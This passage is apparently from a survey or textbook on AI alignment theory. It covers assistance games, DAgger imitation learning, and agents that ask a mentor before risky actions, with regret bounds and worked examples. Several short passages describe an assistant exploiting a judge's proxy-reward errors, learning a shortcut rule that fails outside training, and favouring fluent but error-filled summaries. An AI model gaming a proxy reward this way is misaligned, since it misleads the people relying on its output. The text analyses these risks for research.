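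This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more possible goals than before, but the comparison with current methods is weaker. The imitation assistant had only nine sessions with the expert to learn from, and the researchers did not run a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game. The true reward was also hidden only from the assistant, not from the training algorithm, which had every blueprint and scored each block correctly. No such blueprint exists for a task like writing an accurate summary.

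Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train language models in the same way. The actions would be messages, and the possible goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and fooling the simulated user wouldn't help if the judge still gave a low score.

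However, the judge's score would be a proxy reward, and an assistant could learn to exploit its errors. Training in an assistance game also doesn't guarantee that the finished model tracks its uncertainty. Like the CoinRun agents, the model could learn a simpler rule that earns the same reward in training but fails elsewhere, such as asking a question only when a request resembles the ambiguous ones in the training data.

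### Learning to cooperate

The Minecraft assistant learned to work with a fixed model of a person, but real people also adapt to their assistants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for two players who learn together over many rounds. In each round, the person has a need, which may change from round to round, and chooses an action. The assistant sees that action and responds. Both then see the reward, so the assistant gets bandit feedback and only the need stays hidden.

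The players have to develop a shared code, such as "when I open the annex, write for lawyers". With ten possible needs and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. In the solution, the person follows a plan for both players that rarely changes, and the assistant uses an algorithm that adapts quickly when the plan changes.

The guarantee compares the players' total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The shortfall from that target grows as T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, or as √T if the players start with a shared codebook. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

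These bounds describe long-run growth more than practical performance. If the person and the assistant have five actions each and the unstated constants are set to 1, both bounds exceed the total possible reward even after a million rounds. The bounds also hold only if the person follows her half of the algorithm, which few clients would do, and if the assistant's past actions don't affect her sequence of needs.

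## Acting safely without any reward by asking a mentor

An agent in an assistance game has to work out what a person wants, and it can do a lot of damage if it gets this wrong. A simpler goal is to learn only which actions a mentor would take. A mentor is a person or policy that, when asked, shows what it would do in the agent's place. The agent receives no reward and, unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, doesn't infer one from the mentor's actions.

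### Copying recorded actions

Suppose the mentor is an experienced analyst who summarises reports. The simplest way to learn from her is to record each state she visits and the action she takes there, then train a classifier to predict the action from the state. With enough recordings, by the classification theorem, the classifier disagrees with her in at most a small share ε of the states she visits.

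However, the copy soon leaves those states, because its own actions determine what it sees next. Recordings of an analyst who always opens the right chapter don't show what to do after opening the wrong one. If the assistant opens the wrong chapter once, it is in a situation its training never covered, so its next action is likely to be wrong too.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π over T steps. If π* is the mentor's policy, then

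J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T appears because a longer task has more steps at which the copy can make a mistake, and the other because a mistake can spoil every later step. In some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

For example, suppose ε is 0.001 and the assistant never recovers from a mistake, so it loses 1 on every step from then on. On average, it loses about 5 over a 100-step task, but about 368 over a 1,000-step task. If it always recovered immediately, the average losses would be only 0.1 and 1.

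Ross and colleagues' remedy is to have the mentor label the states that the copy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. Train a policy on the mentor's recorded actions.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the mentor what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and repeat.

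If the resulting policy disagrees with the mentor in a fraction ε of the states it reaches itself, its extra cost over a task of T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the mentor takes over immediately afterwards. For opening the wrong chapter, u might be 2, because the mentor would close it and open the right one. With ε = 0.001, the bound for a 1,000-step task is 2, compared with 1,000 for plain copying.

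Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. But if the mentor can't undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also has to let a half-trained policy make mistakes to find out which states need labels. Those mistakes are acceptable in a racing game, but if the assistant erases the archive, learning afterwards that the analyst would have kept it does little good.

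### Risks that multiply

The agent can avoid such mistakes only if it asks before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this case with the following protocol:

1. The environment shows the agent an input, such as a report and a draft summary.
2. The agent picks an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows her action for that input, and the agent takes it.
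3. The action earns a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent never sees this number.

A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a patient's death after the assistant sends a summary with the wrong dose. The payoff is hidden because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. An assistant that has sent 1,000 unchecked summaries without a catastrophe may have been safe or just lucky.

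The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 in each of 1,000 rounds, it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, the agent has to keep the risk to about 1 in 100,000 per round, and for a million rounds, to about 1 in 100 million.

The usual goal in online learning is too weak for avoiding catastrophe. A total regret of √T over T rounds meets that goal, but if the losses are risks of catastrophe, it means an average risk of 1% per round over 10,000 rounds, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues instead define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds minus the agent's, and require this difference to go to zero as T grows. An agent can achieve this if it knows T in advance and acts more cautiously when T is larger. The share of rounds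 in which it asks for help should also go to zero.

In general, no algorithm can do both. If an agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof uses an environment like this one:

- Every input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range consists of 10,000 equal sections.
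- In each section, one action is perfectly safe. The other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle.
- The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those sections, so it picks the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

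### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The positive result needs two further assumptions. One is local generalisation, which says that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the payoff from taking action a, then for any inputs x and x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant.

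The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that ordinary online learning could learn. Some classes can be learned whatever inputs the environment chooses, while others also need some randomness in the inputs. Suppose the analyst checks every draft whose sensitivity score is above a cut-off unknown to the assistant. An environment that can choose exact scores can always pick one in the range where the assistant is still unsure, so it can cause mistakes indefinitely. If no narrow range of scores is too likely, most scores will fall outside the uncertain range once it is small.

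Under these assumptions, a two-part algorithm is enough. First, a version of Hedge, which updates its weights only after randomly timed questions to the mentor, proposes an action. Then, among the unfamiliar inputs it has already asked about, the agent finds the nearest one where the mentor took that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

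Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each departure adds. Suppose the assistant wants to send a draft, and the analyst once sent a very similar one. Even if she would have held this one back, local generalisation implies that sending it adds little risk. If the assistant departs from her policy 100 times and each departure adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the total added risk is at most about 1%.

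The agent uses no information about the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation.

Performance depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With T = 1,000,000 rounds and n = 1, regret is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions. With n = 10, regret is about 0.52 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions, so it asks in most rounds and is still not very safe.

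Local generalisation is also a demanding assumption for text. Two summaries can differ only in the position of a decimal point, yet one can be fatal. A good measure of distance would treat them as very different, as a doctor would treat two spots on an X-ray that fell on either side of a dangerous size. The agent needs a reliable way to tell when an input is unfamiliar, though it doesn't have to know L or how the measure works. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if every departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, the agent would have to learn her policy without a single mistake.

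### Environments with traps

In that model, the agent's actions don't have to determine its later inputs, and its only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, no resets, and traps. Ordinary regret bounds fail when there are traps, because an agent has to try an action to learn about it. The agent must now also collect a high total reward, although it still never sees any reward.

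The 2025 paper runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. This comparison includes the continuing harm from earlier mistakes, which some theorems ignore. If the agent enters a trap on its first step and the mentor doesn't, all the reward the agent misses afterwards counts against it.

The algorithm is essentially the same as before, with local generalisation applied to the probabilities of moving between states. The proof treats drifting away from the states that the mentor would have reached as the catastrophe. The chance of this is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), and drifting away can lose at most T in reward. Multiplying the two gives a regret of order

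T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

and the number of questions grows at the same rate. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn a high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown environment of this kind.

For a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 when n = 1 and 534,000 when n = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that it grows almost as fast as T when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Recordings of the mentor's earlier work could reduce the number of questions. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and measures distances between states perfectly, which nobody knows how to do for complex inputs.

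### Mentors for agents that also see a reward

Two earlier proposals also use a mentor to avoid irreversible mistakes, but they give the agent a reward as well.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning assumes more about the mentor. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must take a long-term optimal action with a probability above some fixed minimum, but can otherwise perform quite badly. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor's policy. It chooses among them by posterior sampling, like Kosoy's agent for imperceptible rewards, and follows the best policy for the hypothesis it has drawn.

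The agent takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the mentor might take that action too. Such an action is safe because the mentor takes only safe actions. If an action fails this test, the agent lets her act instead and learns from what she does. For example, the assistant won't run an unknown command while it still thinks the analyst might never run it.

Over a horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the agent's total regret is at most of order H^(3/4), and it delegates at most about H^(1/4) times. For a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 32,000 for regret and 32 for delegations. But both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses, N, at least as fast as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, they are at least 1,000 times larger, so the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps.

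*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumptions that there are finitely many hypotheses and that the mentor is safe. It requires only that the agent's list of possible environments and mentor policies, which can be infinite, includes the true ones. The agent collects its most probable hypotheses about the environment until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case among them. It asks the mentor when she might earn considerably more than this worst case, or when every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

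In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. Because the comparison starts from wherever the agent is, it doesn't count losses from earlier mistakes. A separate safety theorem shows that for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designers never thought of that event.

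The proof uses a hypothesis for each such event, for example "the world works as it actually does, except that leaking a client's data makes every later reward zero". Until a leak happens, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the truth does. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking it into account, so the worst-case value of leaking data is zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

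The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the hypothesis's initial probability. If w is 0.001, the designers must set β to 0.99999 to keep the bound at 1%. At β = 0.95, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The designers can raise w by letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, since this makes hypotheses that fit the real world more probable. The agent requires an impractical amount of computation in general, and the performance result doesn't indicate how long learning takes.

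| Approach | Does the agent see a reward? | What must be true of the mentor? | What does the agent achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | No | She can label any state that the agent reaches. | A cost close to hers, if she could recover from its mistakes |
| Plaut and colleagues | No | Her policy belongs to a learnable class, and her actions are almost as safe for similar inputs. | Nearly her safety and, in the 2025 version, nearly her reward |
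| Kosoy | Yes | She never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally. | Nearly the best possible reward, over a long enough horizon |
| Cohen and Hutter | Yes | The agent's list of possible policies includes hers. | At least her performance in the long run, and probably no unprecedented events |

### Doing better than the mentor

The agents that see no reward are only as safe as their mentors. If the analyst has a risk of 1/1,000 per round, an agent with no regret has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. If the analyst sends out every fluent summary without checking it, the assistant will learn to do the same and still have zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend using such methods only with a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor is available.

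Matching a good mentor is still very useful, because one analyst could then supervise far more summaries than she could write. But many people want AI systems that do better than the best available person, and an agent without a reward has little information about how to do that. Suppose the analyst uses two templates equally often. The first produces more accurate summaries in one possible world and the second does in another, but the assistant sees the same things in both, as with the two folders. If it favours the first template, it does better than her in one world and worse by the same amount in the other.

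The assistant could do better than its mentor if her mistakes were random. If she picked the right template 70% of the time, the assistant would be right every time by always using her most common choice. But this assumes that she is right more often than she is wrong. Like the assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, this is an assumption about how her behaviour relates to the true reward. Using her most common choice also doesn't help with mistakes she makes consistently.

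Asking the mentor to approve the agent's plans would let the agent try things she wouldn't have thought of. But Cohen and Hutter warn that she may not recognise that a plan would lead to disaster, even if she would never have come up with it herself. This is a good reason to ask her what she would do rather than whether she approves. Even then, she may struggle to take over halfway through a task. If the agent has read 300 pages and asks her to write the next sentence, she needs to know what was in them.

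A visible reward makes it easier for the agent to outperform the mentor. Kosoy's agent can learn from the mentor which actions are safe and use the reward to choose among them, so the mentor needs to be safe but only occasionally brilliant. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and ½. Their agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But the agent's caution applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it may avoid a useful method of checking figures because nobody has used it before.

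Using a reward to choose among the mentor's actions brings back the risks of optimising a proxy, though the mentor's example limits the damage. Suppose 5% of the analyst's summaries are fluent but contain minor errors, none of them catastrophic. If the reward is highest for those summaries, an assistant that only does things she might do can still learn to write only summaries like these.
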